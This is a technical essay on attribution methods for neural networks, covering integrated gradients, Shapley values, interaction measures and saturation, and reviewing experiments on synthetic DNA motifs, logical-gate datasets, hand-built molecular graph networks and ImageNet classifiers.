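Equal shares also leave out how the inputs work together. At $(1, 1)$ with a zero baseline, the Shapley value gives $(1/2, 1/2)$ for AND, for OR and for the average $(x_1 + x_2)/2$. But if one input is set to 0, AND falls to 0, OR stays at 1, and the average falls to $1/2$.

The second difference measures the part of the joint effect that is not the sum of the separate effects:

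$$F(1,1) - F(1,0) - F(0,1) + F(0,0)$$

This is the interaction between the two inputs. The table adds exclusive OR (XOR), which is true when exactly one input is true.

| Function | $F(1,0)$ and $F(0,1)$ | $F(1,1)$ | Shapley shares at (1, 1) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 | (1/2, 1/2) | +1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | (1/2, 1/2) | -1 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1 | (1/2, 1/2) | 0 |
| XOR | 1 | 0 | (0, 0) | -2 |

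The interaction is positive if each input increases the other's effect and negative if each makes the other partly redundant. With XOR, each input reverses the effect of the other. Both inputs get a share of zero, although changing either one would change the output.

For other inputs, we replace the ones with the actual values. At $(1, 3)$, the minimum has an interaction of $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$, and neither input has any effect by itself. The maximum has separate effects of 1 and 3 and an interaction of $3 - 1 - 3 + 0 = -1$. The Shapley value gives each input its separate effect plus half the interaction. Integrated gradients gives the whole interaction to the smaller input in both cases, so that input's credit is $0 + 1 = 1$ for the minimum and $1 - 1 = 0$ for the maximum. The two methods therefore differ only in how they divide the interaction, and we can avoid dividing it by reporting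 it as a separate number.

The interaction also doesn't depend on the encoding. Integrated gradients gave the product, the ReLU unit and the minimum three different splits at $(1, 0.5)$, but all three have an interaction of 0.5 there, because the calculation uses only the four corner values, where all three agree. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that integrated gradients doesn't address interactions between inputs or the logic a network uses.

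### Measuring interactions in networks

With $d$ inputs, there are $2^d$ subsets, and each can have its own interaction. Most methods therefore report only pairs and spread larger interactions over them. For example, the Shapley-Taylor index averages a pair's second difference over different sets of other inputs that are already present. For the minimum of three inputs at $(1, 1, 1)$, it gives each pair $1/3$. It gives the same shares for the average of the three pairwise minima, even though that function outputs $1/3$ when only two inputs are present and the three-way minimum outputs 0. Equal shares among pairs can therefore hide how a function combines its inputs, just as equal shares among single inputs can. Computing such indices exactly takes many runs of the network, so SHAP-IQ, introduced by Fumagalli and colleagues in 2023, estimates them from a sample of subsets.

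Integrated Hessians, a 2021 method by Janizek and colleagues, uses gradients instead. It treats the credit that integrated gradients gives to $x_1$ as a function of all the inputs, and applies integrated gradients again. For the product $x_1 x_2$, the credit of $x_1$ is $x_1 x_2/2$. Applying the method again at $(1, 1)$ assigns $1/4$ to $x_1$ itself and $1/4$ to the influence of $x_2$ on $x_1$. With the two corresponding terms for $x_2$, the total is 1. Each term for one input's influence on the other is $-1/4$ for the OR $x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$ and 0 for the average, so the method distinguishes the three functions. But it assigns half of the product's interaction to the terms for single inputs, even though neither input has any effect alone.

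Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, call this leakage. They also note a more basic difficulty with such methods: the second derivatives they use are zero almost everywhere in ordinary ReLU networks. The slopes are constant on each straight piece of the network's function and change only at the kinks, which a calculation that samples points along a line will almost never hit exactly.

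The usual solution is to replace each ReLU with a smooth function, which spreads the change in slope over a small region around the kink. This makes the second derivatives usable, but it doesn't recover the full interaction of a minimum. With a zero baseline, Integrated Hessians of the smoothed minimum at $(1, 3)$ gives each of the two terms between the inputs about 0.12 for $t = 0.1$ and about 0.02 for $t = 0.01$, although the actual interaction is close to 1 in both cases. As the smoothed function approaches the minimum, the measured interaction approaches zero, because the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 3)$ never crosses the kink.

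Baniecki and colleagues avoid second derivatives. They ask how much an input's attribution changes when other inputs are present, and use the Shapley value to divide this change among those inputs. With two inputs, the influence of $x_2$ on the attribution of $x_1$ is simply

$$\varphi_{2 \to 1} = (\text{credit of } x_1 \text{ at } (x_1, x_2)) - (\text{credit of } x_1 \text{ when } x_2 \text{ has its baseline value})$$

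For the minimum, integrated gradients gives $x_1$ a credit of 1 at $(1, 3)$ and 0 at $(1, 0)$, so $\varphi_{2 \to 1} = 1$ and all of $x_1$'s credit depends on $x_2$. It gives $x_2$ no credit with or without $x_1$, so $\varphi_{1 \to 2} = 0$. For the maximum, $x_1$ gets a credit of 1 at $(1, 0)$ but 0 at $(1, 3)$, so $\varphi_{2 \to 1} = -1$. These values explain why $x_1$ gets its credit and show the dependence that Shrikumar and colleagues found missing, without changing the original attributions.

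The method works with any attribution technique that can handle inputs at their baseline values. Baniecki and colleagues tested it on vision-language models, which score how well a text matches an image. They combined four labelled pictures in a grid and measured how much of the interaction fell between each word and its picture. With all four objects named, an ordinary attention map for CLIP scored 0.25, the same as chance, and its extended version scored 0.90. The ordinary map gives each part of the image one score for the whole text, so it could hardly match individual words to pictures.

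Interactions also take more computation, because the new method needs attributions for many combinations of present and absent inputs. Baniecki and colleagues calculate these attributions exactly for fewer than 20 inputs and generally recommend sampling for more. They concede that interactions are harder for the reader to take in, too, since 20 inputs already have 190 pairs.

### What attributions cannot show about small changes

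No way of sharing the credit can remove the limit that Bilodeau and colleagues prove: attributions from complete and linear methods can be no better than guessing at the effect of a small change. The reason is easiest to see with one input. Consider two functions with a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 1:

$$f_1(x) = \left|x - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| \qquad f_2(x) = 1 - \left|x - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

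Both functions equal $1/2$ at the baseline and at the input, so every complete method gives $x$ a credit of 0 in both cases. But a slight increase in $x$ raises $f_1$ and lowers $f_2$. Gradient times input, which isn't complete, gives $x$ a credit of 1 for $f_1$ and $-1$ for $f_2$.

The theorem extends this to many inputs by using models that depend on only one of them. Under linearity, that input must get the same credit as it would alone, and under completeness, that credit must equal the change in output from the baseline. We can then choose any behaviour near the actual input and any credit, and bend the function between the baseline and the actual input so that it has both. The proof needs a baseline that isn't always close to the actual input, and a class of models large enough to contain these bent functions, such as ReLU networks of reasonable size.

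No rule that predicts from the attributions whether the output rises or falls can beat guessing in the worst case. The rule's lowest chance of being correct among models whose output rises, plus its lowest chance among models whose output falls, is at most 1, and by this measure a coin toss does equally well. By contrast, the plain gradient, where it exists, can always show whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change.

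The theorem concerns the worst models in the class, and the networks people train might be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem also occurs outside contrived cases. One is a calculation for the models $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. For a range of baselines, a complete and linear attribution differs in sign from the slope in 25 to 50 percent of these models.

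The other is an experiment on eight datasets of tables and images. For each dataset, it used ten trained networks and 20 examples, and varied one input at a time by up to 10 percent of its range in each direction. It tested whether attributions could predict if raising the input would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on the Shapley value, were close to random guessing on both tasks. The plain gradient sometimes did better on simple tables, but was no better than guessing on images.

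## Experiments on networks with known logic

The examples so far are hand-written functions, and Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem concerns the worst models in a large class. Neither shows how often attributions miss a needed input in a network that learned its task from data. To measure that, researchers need to know which inputs the task or the network requires. They can train a network on data built from known logic, or set the network's weights by hand.

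### Two motifs in simulated DNA

Shrikumar and colleagues reported an early experiment of this kind in 2017. It used motifs, which are short patterns of DNA letters that gene-regulating proteins bind to. The researchers inserted up to three copies each of the motifs for two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, into random 200-letter sequences. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1 and a quarter neither. They then trained one network with three outputs, for "both present", "GATA1 present" and "TAL1 present". The "both" output is an AND of the other two.

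For each test sequence, they found the five stretches of letters that best matched each motif and added up the attributions within each stretch. On the "both" output, a good method should give high scores to both motifs, and higher scores when they occur together than when one occurs alone. On the "GATA1 present" output, a good method should give TAL1 a low score. All the methods that need a baseline used the background frequencies of the four letters, so gradient times input here multiplies each slope by the input minus those frequencies, instead of by the input itself.

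In some sequences that contained both motifs, gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule each gave a strong match to TAL1 a total score of zero or less on the "both" output. A match counted as strong if its log-odds score was above 7, which makes it more than a hundred times as likely under the motif as under the background. Shrikumar and colleagues eliminated these misses by using RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately, in the network's fully connected layer and keeping Rescale in the two earlier layers.

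Only the rule in one layer changed in that comparison, so Rescale must have been losing TAL1's credit where positive and negative contributions met in that layer. Saturation is an unlikely cause, because Rescale and integrated gradients both handle it. A unit that computed something like a minimum would produce such misses. For example, in a sequence with three copies of TAL1 and one of GATA1, GATA1 could be the smaller input and get all the credit.

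But the experiment doesn't establish that the network contained a minimum, because the researchers knew the logic of the labels, but training determined how the network computed it. Some of the missed matches may also have had negative scores, which integrated gradients never gives to an input of a minimum if that input rises steadily from its baseline value. To check whether the network needed TAL1 in those sequences, one could replace the motif with background letters and see whether the "both" output falls.

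A method can also avoid misses and still give misleading scores. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, never missed TAL1 either. But it gave TAL1 positive scores on the "GATA1 present" output, where TAL1 is irrelevant, and its scores on the "both" output were no higher when the two motifs occurred together.

Gradient times input also showed the threshold effect. Its scores rose suddenly at a log-odds of about 7 and hardly distinguished between stronger matches. As a result, it could give far too much credit to a weak match, such as a chance occurrence of CAGTTG, which differs from the TAL1 motif CAGATG by one letter. The scores from integrated gradients and DeepLIFT rose more gradually.

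### Logical gates with irrelevant inputs

In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Leonid Schwenke and Martin Atzmueller test 14 attribution methods on a larger set of tasks, 21 datasets of logical formulas called ANDOR. The simplest formulas have a single AND, OR or XOR gate with four inputs. In the others, several two- or three-input gates feed into another gate. The datasets also contain inputs that don't affect the correct answer.

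Schwenke and Atzmueller trained small convolutional networks and two-layer Transformers on these tasks. Because the datasets contain every possible combination of inputs, they could check thoroughly whether a network had learned the formula. About three quarters of the networks reached 100 percent accuracy, and the main results use only those.

The central measure, "needed information below baseline", compares the scores of needed inputs with those of irrelevant ones. "Baseline" here means the irrelevant inputs, not the starting point of integrated gradients. Suppose the two inputs of a true AND score 0.4 and 0.1, and two irrelevant inputs score 0.12 and 0.02. The method fails on this sample because the needed input at 0.1 ranks below the irrelevant input at 0.12. If the inputs are redundant, as when both inputs of an OR are true, at least one of them has to count as relevant.

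This test is strict, because if the four scores in the example were random, both needed inputs would outrank both irrelevant ones only one time in six. For five of the methods, the table shows the share of samples on which each method failed, averaged so that true and false answers have equal weight. It also shows the share of all relevant inputs, including redundant ones, that scored below the highest-scoring irrelevant input.

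| Method | Samples with a needed input missed | Relevant inputs missed | Treatment of negative scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 26.4% | 21.5% | Absolute value |
| DeepLIFT | 32.2% | 26.1% | Set to zero |
| Feature permutation | 35.1% | 27.6% | Set to zero |
| KernelSHAP | 45.2% | 35.8% | Set to zero |
| SHAP-IQ | 51.9% | 35.4% | Unchanged |

Feature permutation shuffles an input's values between samples and measures how the output changes. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of input combinations. Integrated gradients had the lowest failure rate of all 14 methods in both columns, but missed a needed input in about a quarter of the samples. No method captured all the needed information in any group of datasets.

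### Why the ANDOR result doesn't settle the dispute

Integrated gradients did best even though it gives one input of a minimum no credit, while the Shapley value gives both inputs equal credit. One explanation is that the networks may not have computed AND as a minimum. They learned it from examples, and could just as well have added the inputs and applied a threshold, in which case integrated gradients gives both inputs some credit.

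The measure also depends only on the order of the scores, not on how a method divides the credit. A method that gives the two inputs of an AND credits of 0.99 and 0.01 would pass if every irrelevant input scored below 0.01, while a method that gives each 0.5 would fail if an irrelevant input scored 0.6.

The way the datasets represent true and false matters even more. Most of them use 1 for true and $-1$ for false. Schwenke and Atzmueller ran integrated gradients with the software library Captum, which by default uses a baseline of zeros, halfway between false and true, and they don't mention choosing another. Suppose a network computed exactly $\min(x_1, x_2)$, and consider the false AND at $(1, -1)$. The point at $\alpha$ is $(\alpha, -\alpha)$, so $x_2$ is the smaller input along the whole line, and the false input gets all the credit, $(0, -1)$. That is correct by the standard of the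 ANDOR experiments, because one false input is enough to explain a false AND.

For a maximum at $(1, -1)$, the credits are $(1, 0)$, and the one true input is also enough to explain why an OR is true. One-sided credit would be a mistake only when an explanation needs both inputs, as when an AND is true. Both inputs are then 1, so the credits for a minimum depend on how the software handles ties. A few datasets use four values, but as labels rather than degrees of truth, with $-1/3$ and 1 meaning true and $-1$ and $1/3$ meaning false. ANDOR therefore has no counterpart to the case researchers disagree about, a minimum of two unequal positive amounts such as $(1, 3)$.

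If every input had a baseline of $-1$, the false input to the same minimum would get no credit at $(1, -1)$, because it would equal its baseline. Any irrelevant input with a nonzero score would then outrank it.

The treatment of negative scores has a similar effect. In the example above, the false input has a credit of $-1$. It ranks first by absolute value, ranks last if the score is left unchanged, and gets no credit if negative scores are set to zero. Schwenke and Atzmueller tried all three treatments for every method and kept the one with the fewest failures on this measure. Each method is therefore judged by its best result, but the treatments differ between methods, and the same results were used both to choose the treatments and to compare the methods.

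XOR also shows how much the representation matters. With 0 for false and 1 for true, XOR is $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$, and integrated gradients and the Shapley value give both inputs zero credit at $(1, 1)$ from a baseline of zeros. With $-1$ for false, XOR becomes $(1 - x_1x_2)/2$, which falls from $1/2$ at the baseline to 0 at $(1, 1)$. Both methods then give each input $-1/4$, which could outrank an irrelevant input if inputs are ranked by absolute value.

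The high failure rates of KernelSHAP and SHAP-IQ are also weak evidence about equal shares. Schwenke and Atzmueller suspect that the problem is the networks' real-valued outputs, which can shift slightly when an irrelevant input changes. SHAP-IQ scores pairs of inputs, and to compare it with the other methods they gave each input the largest score among its pairs, which discards much of the information about interactions. DeepLIFT's result doesn't test RevealCancel, because Captum implements only the Rescale rule. Gradient times input was not among the 14 methods, so the experiment can't show how much averaging gradients along the line helps.

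In a second test, Schwenke and Atzmueller masked every input that scored no higher than the highest-scoring irrelevant input, then trained a new network on what remained. If a mask hides an input that the formula needs, the new network shouldn't be able to work out the answer. Yet the new networks were often more accurate than the visible inputs alone allowed, because the pattern of masks contained information about the answer. For instance, if a method hides $x_1$ only when an AND is false, a masked $x_1$ reveals that the AND is false. The new networks' accuracy differed from what the formula allowed by an average of 22 percentage points for integrated gradients, the smallest difference of any method, and 36 points for DeepLIFT. Measuring accuracy after masking and retraining could therefore make an attribution method look better than it is.

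Integrated gradients did worse when the researchers compared scores between samples. They averaged the scores for each value of each input and used the averages as weights in a simple classifier. The classifier was right about 50 percent of the time with integrated gradients and 69 percent with the best method. So a score of 5 in one sample may not mean the same as a score of 5 in another.

All of these results treat an input as irrelevant if the formula ignores it. But a network with perfect accuracy can still let such an input shift its output slightly without changing the answer. An attribution to that input would then describe the network correctly, even though it counts as an error for the task. Schwenke and Atzmueller acknowledge this limitation.

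### Networks built by hand

Building the network removes that uncertainty. *XAI-Units* (Lee and Wong, 2025) pairs synthetic datasets with models whose internal mechanisms are known. Each pair tests one type of behaviour, such as interactions between inputs, contributions that cancel, or outputs that jump, much as a unit test checks one function of a program. The benchmark specifies in advance which attributions are desirable. This is uncontroversial for many behaviours, but researchers disagree about the right attribution for a minimum. At $(1, 3)$, integrated gradients would fail a benchmark that expected $(0.5, 0.5)$, and the Shapley value would fail one that expected $(1, 0)$.

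Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, check only whether the atoms that a network uses score higher than the other atoms in a molecule. Their benchmark consists of 14 networks with hand-set weights, each detecting one chemical motif (a particular arrangement of atoms and bonds). They tested the networks on millions of real molecules and found no errors.

The networks are graph neural networks, which pass messages between neighbouring atoms. An atom's input is a list of zeros with a 1 for its element and another 1 for its number of hydrogens. Each message is a product of three terms, which describe the sending atom, the receiving atom and the bond between them:

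$$\text{message} = \text{ReLU}(\text{sender}) \cdot \text{ReLU}(\text{receiver}) \cdot \text{ReLU}(\text{bond})$$

The product works as an AND, since the message is zero if any of the three terms is zero. The receiving atom adds up its messages, and a negative bias sets how large the sum must be for a positive output. For example, $\text{ReLU}(\text{sum} - 3)$ is positive only if at least four messages of size 1 arrive. Later layers combine small patterns into larger ones, until one atom has all the features of the motif.

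At the end, the network has to report whether this happened at any atom, which is an OR over all the atoms. Let $p_i$ be the product of the final features at atom $i$. One version of the network outputs the largest $p_i$. The other version outputs

$$\text{ReLU}\Big(1 - \prod_i \text{ReLU}(1 - p_i)\Big)$$

If any $p_i$ is at least 1, the product is 0 and the output is 1. Setting all of an atom's features to zero has the same effect as removing the atom, so a baseline of zeros here means that no atoms are present.

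The table shows how often an atom in the motif outranks one outside it, averaged over the 14 motifs. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | Output is the largest $p_i$ | Output uses the product |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.987 | 0.989 |

Gradient times input fails completely on the second version because the output saturates at 1 once the motif is present. Integrated gradients recovers the credit, as it did in the smaller examples of saturation.

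On the first version, the two gradient methods have the same average to three decimal places for 13 of the 14 motifs. Hesse and colleagues' result for homogeneous functions helps explain this. Multiplying the input of such a function by a positive number multiplies its output by a fixed power of that number. Without biases, these networks are homogeneous, so integrated gradients equals gradient times input divided by a constant, and the two methods rank the atoms in the same order.

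Both methods lose accuracy on the first version when a molecule contains several copies of the motif, because the maximum passes the gradient to only one copy. For one motif, the average falls to 0.870. Matuszek and colleagues label the atoms of every copy as part of the correct explanation, so they count the other copies as missed. By the standard of the ANDOR experiments, the same attribution could be correct, because one copy would be enough to explain the positive output.

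The Shapley values were estimated from a limited number of samples, which made them less reliable on larger motifs. For the largest motif, they ranked the atoms perfectly in only 3 of 22 molecules, while integrated gradients did so in all 22. More samples improved the results, so errors in the estimates are not necessarily errors in the exact Shapley values.

### A carbon atom at half strength

On the version that uses the product, integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in every test molecule for 11 of the 14 motifs. It failed most often on a motif that contains a nitrogen atom with carbon neighbours, where it made at least one mistake in 173 of 1,137 molecules. Matuszek and colleagues traced one such mistake through the network.

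In that molecule, the nitrogen has four carbon neighbours, but one of them is not part of the motif. Removing this extra carbon leaves the output at 1, but integrated gradients gives the carbon more credit than two of the atoms in the motif.

The reason is the way the network counts. One of its features detects a nitrogen with at least four carbon neighbours. At the point $\alpha$ on the line from the baseline, each carbon sends a message of size $\alpha^3$, because all three terms in the product are equal to $\alpha$. The feature therefore has the value

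$$\text{ReLU}(4\alpha^3 - 3)$$

It is off until $\alpha$ reaches about 0.91. After that, a slight increase in any of the four carbons, including the one outside the motif, raises it. The increase passes through the later layers to the output, and the slope for the extra carbon spikes at about $\alpha = 0.98$. At the actual input the output is flat again, but the integrated gradients total still includes the spike.

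Ablation gives the extra carbon no credit because the network has a separate circuit for a nitrogen with three carbon neighbours. The circuit for four carbons detects the motif when all four are present, and the circuit for three takes over when the extra carbon is removed. But if the extra carbon is at half strength and the other atoms are at full strength, the carbon count is 3.5. The circuit for four is then too weak to detect the motif but still strong enough to switch off the circuit for three, so the output drops to 0. The output therefore does depend on the strength of this carbon, but only at strengths that no molecule can have.

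A similar failure occurs for another motif in 2 of 31 molecules. In one of them, a carbon in a ring outside the motif gets more credit than a nitrogen group in the motif. The slope is again positive only on a short stretch near the end of the line.

### Two networks with the same answers

Matuszek and colleagues tested how far a network's construction can affect the credits by rebuilding the network for one of the smallest motifs, a carbon with one hydrogen, a double bond to oxygen and a single bond to another atom. The original network has one layer of messages, and integrated gradients ranks the atoms perfectly in all 9,999 test molecules. The new network has six layers and made no errors on a million molecules, but integrated gradients ranks the atoms perfectly in only 7.6 percent of the molecules tested.

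The extra layers multiply each relevant feature by another feature that is on for every atom with at least one neighbour, so they pass the relevant features of those atoms along unchanged. In a real molecule, this makes no difference to the answer. On the line from the baseline, however, the neighbours are only partly present, so increasing them raises the output.

A small example has the same structure. Let $x_1$ be the relevant feature and let $x_2$ and $x_3$ be two neighbours that are always 1 in real data. Compare these functions at $(1, 1, 1)$ with a baseline of zeros:

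$$f = \min(1, x_1) \qquad g = \min\big(1, \; x_1(x_2 + x_3)\big)$$

Both $f$ and $g$ output 1, and removing one neighbour doesn't change either output. The credits for $f$ are $(1, 0, 0)$. The output of $g$ is $2\alpha^2$ until it reaches 1 at $\alpha \approx 0.71$, and its credits are $(0.5, 0.25, 0.25)$, so the neighbours together get half the credit even though the output never depends on which of them is present.

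Integrated gradients doesn't violate implementation invariance here, because the two molecular networks are different functions. They agree on real molecules but not on the partial molecules along the line. The three versions of AND are also different functions, although they all output 0.5 at $(1, 0.5)$. Matuszek and colleagues designed the second network to cause the failure, and they stress that their benchmark shows what can go wrong and why, but not how common the failure is in trained networks.

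### An AND that credits both sides

They also built an AND from a standard type of graph layer. This network detects whether a molecule contains both a fluorine atom attached to another atom and a carbonyl group, which is a carbon with a double bond to oxygen. When the network finds either pattern once, it produces a signal of $\tanh(1) \approx 0.76$. The final step adds the two signals and applies a sigmoid:

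$$\sigma(s_F + s_{CO} - 1.51)$$

The network outputs about 0.503 when a molecule contains both patterns and at most about 0.32 when it contains only one. An output above 0.5 counts as a yes, and the network classified a million molecules without error.

None of the attribution methods does well on this network. Integrated gradients and gradient times input both have an average ranking score of 0.71 and don't rank the atoms perfectly in any of the 9,999 molecules. In the molecules that Matuszek and colleagues inspected, both methods missed the oxygen and the atom attached to the fluorine, but they credited the fluorine and the carbon of the carbonyl group, so both sides of the AND got some credit.

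The oxygen gets no credit because the network represents oxygen as a list of zeros, which is also the baseline. The atom attached to the fluorine matters because it receives the fluorine's message, but its own features add nothing to the signal. An explanation method that varied the connections between atoms might detect this atom's role.

Integrated gradients credits both signals whenever both are positive, because the final step applies a sigmoid to their sum. If the AND used a minimum instead of the sum, the method could have given all the credit to the weaker signal.

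Elsewhere, Matuszek and colleagues replaced the products in their messages with the minimum of the three terms to see whether this would help two other explanation methods, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer. It didn't, and they report no integrated gradients results for these networks. The first layer would be a poor test of one-sided credit anyway, because when the sender, receiver and bond all match, their terms are equal at every point on the line from zero. The whole line then lies on the kink of the minimum, so integrated gradients is undefined.

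## Saturation measured in image classifiers

In Matuszek and colleagues' hand-built networks, the output saturated because of the formula in the last step. Networks trained on photographs have no such hand-written formula, and their correct attributions are unknown. Researchers can still measure whether a trained network's output flattens by gradually brightening an image from black.

### Two early findings

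Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, measured saturation in Inception, a 22-layer network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They raised the brightness of thirty photographs from zero to its actual level and recorded the score of the top class. The score leveled off for all thirty photographs, in most cases by the time brightness reached 20 percent of its actual level.

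*Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, a later post by the same researchers on The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, gives figures for one photograph. Inception gives the label "fireboat" a score of 0.999961, but the gradient times input credits of all the pixels add up to only $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$, less than a twenty-thousandth of the score. The credits also highlight pixels below a bridge that seem unrelated to the boat.

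Most of that gap comes from the softmax, the last step of the network, which turns the class scores into probabilities. A probability $p$ cannot rise above 1, but the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, have no upper limit. The slope of the log-odds with respect to each pixel is the slope of $p$ divided by $p(1-p)$, which is about $3.9 \times 10^{-5}$ here. Applied to the log-odds, gradient times input would therefore give a total of about 1.2. The log-odds are about 10 for this photograph and negative for any image with $p$ near zero, so gradient times input would still miss most of the change. This agrees with the 2016 paper, which found that the scores before the softmax and the values in the intermediate layers also flatten.

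The 2016 paper also tested whether the pixels with large gradients mattered. In a photograph of a reflex camera, most of them lay to the left of or above the camera. Blacking out those areas raised the score from 0.9938 to 0.9966, so the high score didn't require them.

Shrikumar and colleagues got a different result on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained a network to 99.2 percent accuracy and tried to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3, by erasing pixels. For each attribution method, they ranked the pixels by how much more credit each received for the original digit than for the target. They then erased up to 157 pixels, a fifth of the image, and measured how far the log-odds moved towards the target. Over 1,000 images, integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, and averaging the gradients over 10 points instead of 5 made little difference.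 Shrikumar and colleagues inferred that saturation and threshold effects are uncommon on MNIST.

This inference is plausible, although the test depends only on the order of the pixels. Hesse and colleagues' result offers one possible explanation, since the two methods would give nearly the same results if the network's biases had little effect. DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule did better than both, and replacing it with the Rescale rule in various layers made the results worse. So in that network, cancelling contributions may have caused more missed credit than saturation did.

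The two findings are compatible because the amount of saturation differs between networks. Even in the 2016 paper, the output of a network that screens molecules was flat only over about the last tenth of the line from the baseline to the input.

### How much credit comes from the flat part

In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) found that the flat part of the line contributes disproportionately to the credits. They split the line at the first point where the output passes 90 percent of its total change, and calculated credits for each part separately. The two sets of credits add up to ordinary integrated gradients. By completeness, the credits from the steep part total 90 percent of the change in output, and those from the flat part total 10 percent.

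They applied this to 2,500 ImageNet photographs and three networks, using the class score before the softmax. The table shows the averages. The size of a set of credits is the sum of their absolute values.

| | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point on the line where the output reaches 90% of its change | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Size of the flat part's credits, relative to the steep part's | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
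| Faithfulness, whole line | 0.249 | 0.146 | 0.128 |
| Faithfulness, steep part only | 0.284 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Faithfulness, flat part only | 0.157 | 0.088 | 0.081 |

In Inception-v3, the flat part accounts for 10 percent of the change in output, but its credits are 2.5 times as large as those of the steep part. When Miglani and colleagues moved the split so that the steep part covered 99 percent of the change, the flat part's credits were still 1.6 times as large as the steep part's.

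This is possible because completeness fixes only the sum of the credits, so large positive and negative credits can cancel. A function of two inputs shows how:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1, \; 2x_1 + 2x_2) + 2x_1 - 2x_2$$

On the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, the last two terms cancel, so the output rises to 1 in the first quarter and then stays there. In the first quarter, the slopes are 4 and 0, which gives credits of $(1, 0)$. On the rest of the line, the slopes are 2 and $-2$, which gives credits of $(1.5, -1.5)$. The flat part's credits add up to zero, but their absolute values add up to 3, compared with 1 for the steep part.

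The slopes in the earlier examples of saturation were all zero. Here the output is flat along the line but still changes in other directions. The flat part gives $x_2$ negative credit, which reflects a real effect, since setting $x_2$ to 0 raises the output from 1 to 3. The steep part alone gives $x_2$ no credit. Dropping the flat part could therefore remove useful information as well as noise, and only a test on the network can show which matters more.

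Miglani and colleagues tested this by setting pixels to zero a tenth of the image at a time, once from the top of the ranking and once from the bottom. They used the area between the two output curves as a faithfulness score, where 0 means it makes no difference which end goes first. Keeping only the steep part, a method they call Split IG, raised the score from 0.249 to 0.284 for Inception-v3 and by similar proportions for the other two networks. It also made the attributions less sensitive to small random changes in the image. But the flat part alone still scored well above 0, so it contained some information about which pixels mattered.

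They attribute the flat part's influence to its length, since its slopes are smaller than those of the steep part. That fits Inception-v3, where the flat part covers 72 percent of the line on average. It explains VGG-19 less well, because the two parts are about equally long there but the flat part's credits are still 1.8 times as large.

Gradient times input works better on the score before the softmax, but integrated gradients can benefit from using the probability instead, because the factor $p(1-p)$ shrinks the slopes on the flat part when $p$ is close to 1. Miglani and colleagues note that this works only for confident predictions, and advise users to plot the output along the line before relying on the total.

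### Other ways to avoid the flat part

Split IG counts every point before the split fully and every point after it not at all. Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, make the weighting gradual by multiplying each slope by the rate at which the output is rising:

$$(x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} \cdot \frac{dF}{d\alpha} \, d\alpha$$

With this method, points where the output is flat contribute nothing. The paper states that the method keeps completeness, but the formula doesn't support this. For $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, the output rises at a rate of 2 over the first half of the line, so $x$ gets a credit of 2 although the output changes by only 1. The credits can still be useful for ranking pixels.

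Their method also places more of its sample points where the output changes quickly, which explains much of its advantage. They tested it by restoring pixels to a blurred image in order of credit and averaging the class score. For a ResNet-101 network, ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.513. The new weighting raised this to 0.546, and adding the new sampling raised it to 0.586. The new sampling alone gave 0.532.

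Guided IG, which Kapishnikov and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces the straight line used by integrated gradients with a path that depends on the network. At each step it moves the inputs whose slopes are closest to zero. Sarpong and Commey point out that it is still a path method, so its credits are complete.

*IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) also changes the baseline. It takes a reference image from another class and alters the original image in small steps, each of which brings the network's internal representation closer to that of the reference. The final image becomes the baseline, and the steps in reverse become the path.

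Their toy example is $\max(x_1, x_2 - 1)$ at $(3, 3)$, with $(0, 0)$ as the reference. On the straight line from the reference, $x_1$ is always larger than $x_2 - 1$, so integrated gradients gives $x_2$ no credit, which they consider unintuitive. Their method follows a bent path that ends at the baseline $(0, 1)$, and it gives $x_2$ some credit. This credit depends on the bend, because $x_1$ is also larger than $x_2 - 1$ on the straight line from $(0, 1)$. The example doesn't show saturation, because the output rises steadily along the original line. It belongs to the familiar dispute over how to credit the inputs of a maximum, and ablating $x_2$ would leave the output at 3.

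Researchers disagree about whether the early part of the line deserves more weight. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages the results for many baselines along the line, which gives the most weight to points near the input. With evenly spaced baselines, $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$ gets a credit of only 0.25, because the output rises where the weights are low.

Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, object that images near the baseline influence integrated gradients as much as images near the one being explained. They moved a small bump in a function of two inputs around a circle and recorded the attributions at $(1, 1)$. The attributions changed substantially when the bump crossed the line from the baseline to $(1, 1)$, even though the bump was far from $(1, 1)$. Split IG uses only the early part of this line,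 on average the first 28 percent in Inception-v3, where the photographs are still faint.

### Evaluations that disagree

Walker and colleagues compared several of these methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, using three networks and four tests. Split IG and Guided IG both did better than ordinary integrated gradients in all twelve comparisons, and Integrated Decision Gradients did best. This confirms the original Split IG result on different networks.

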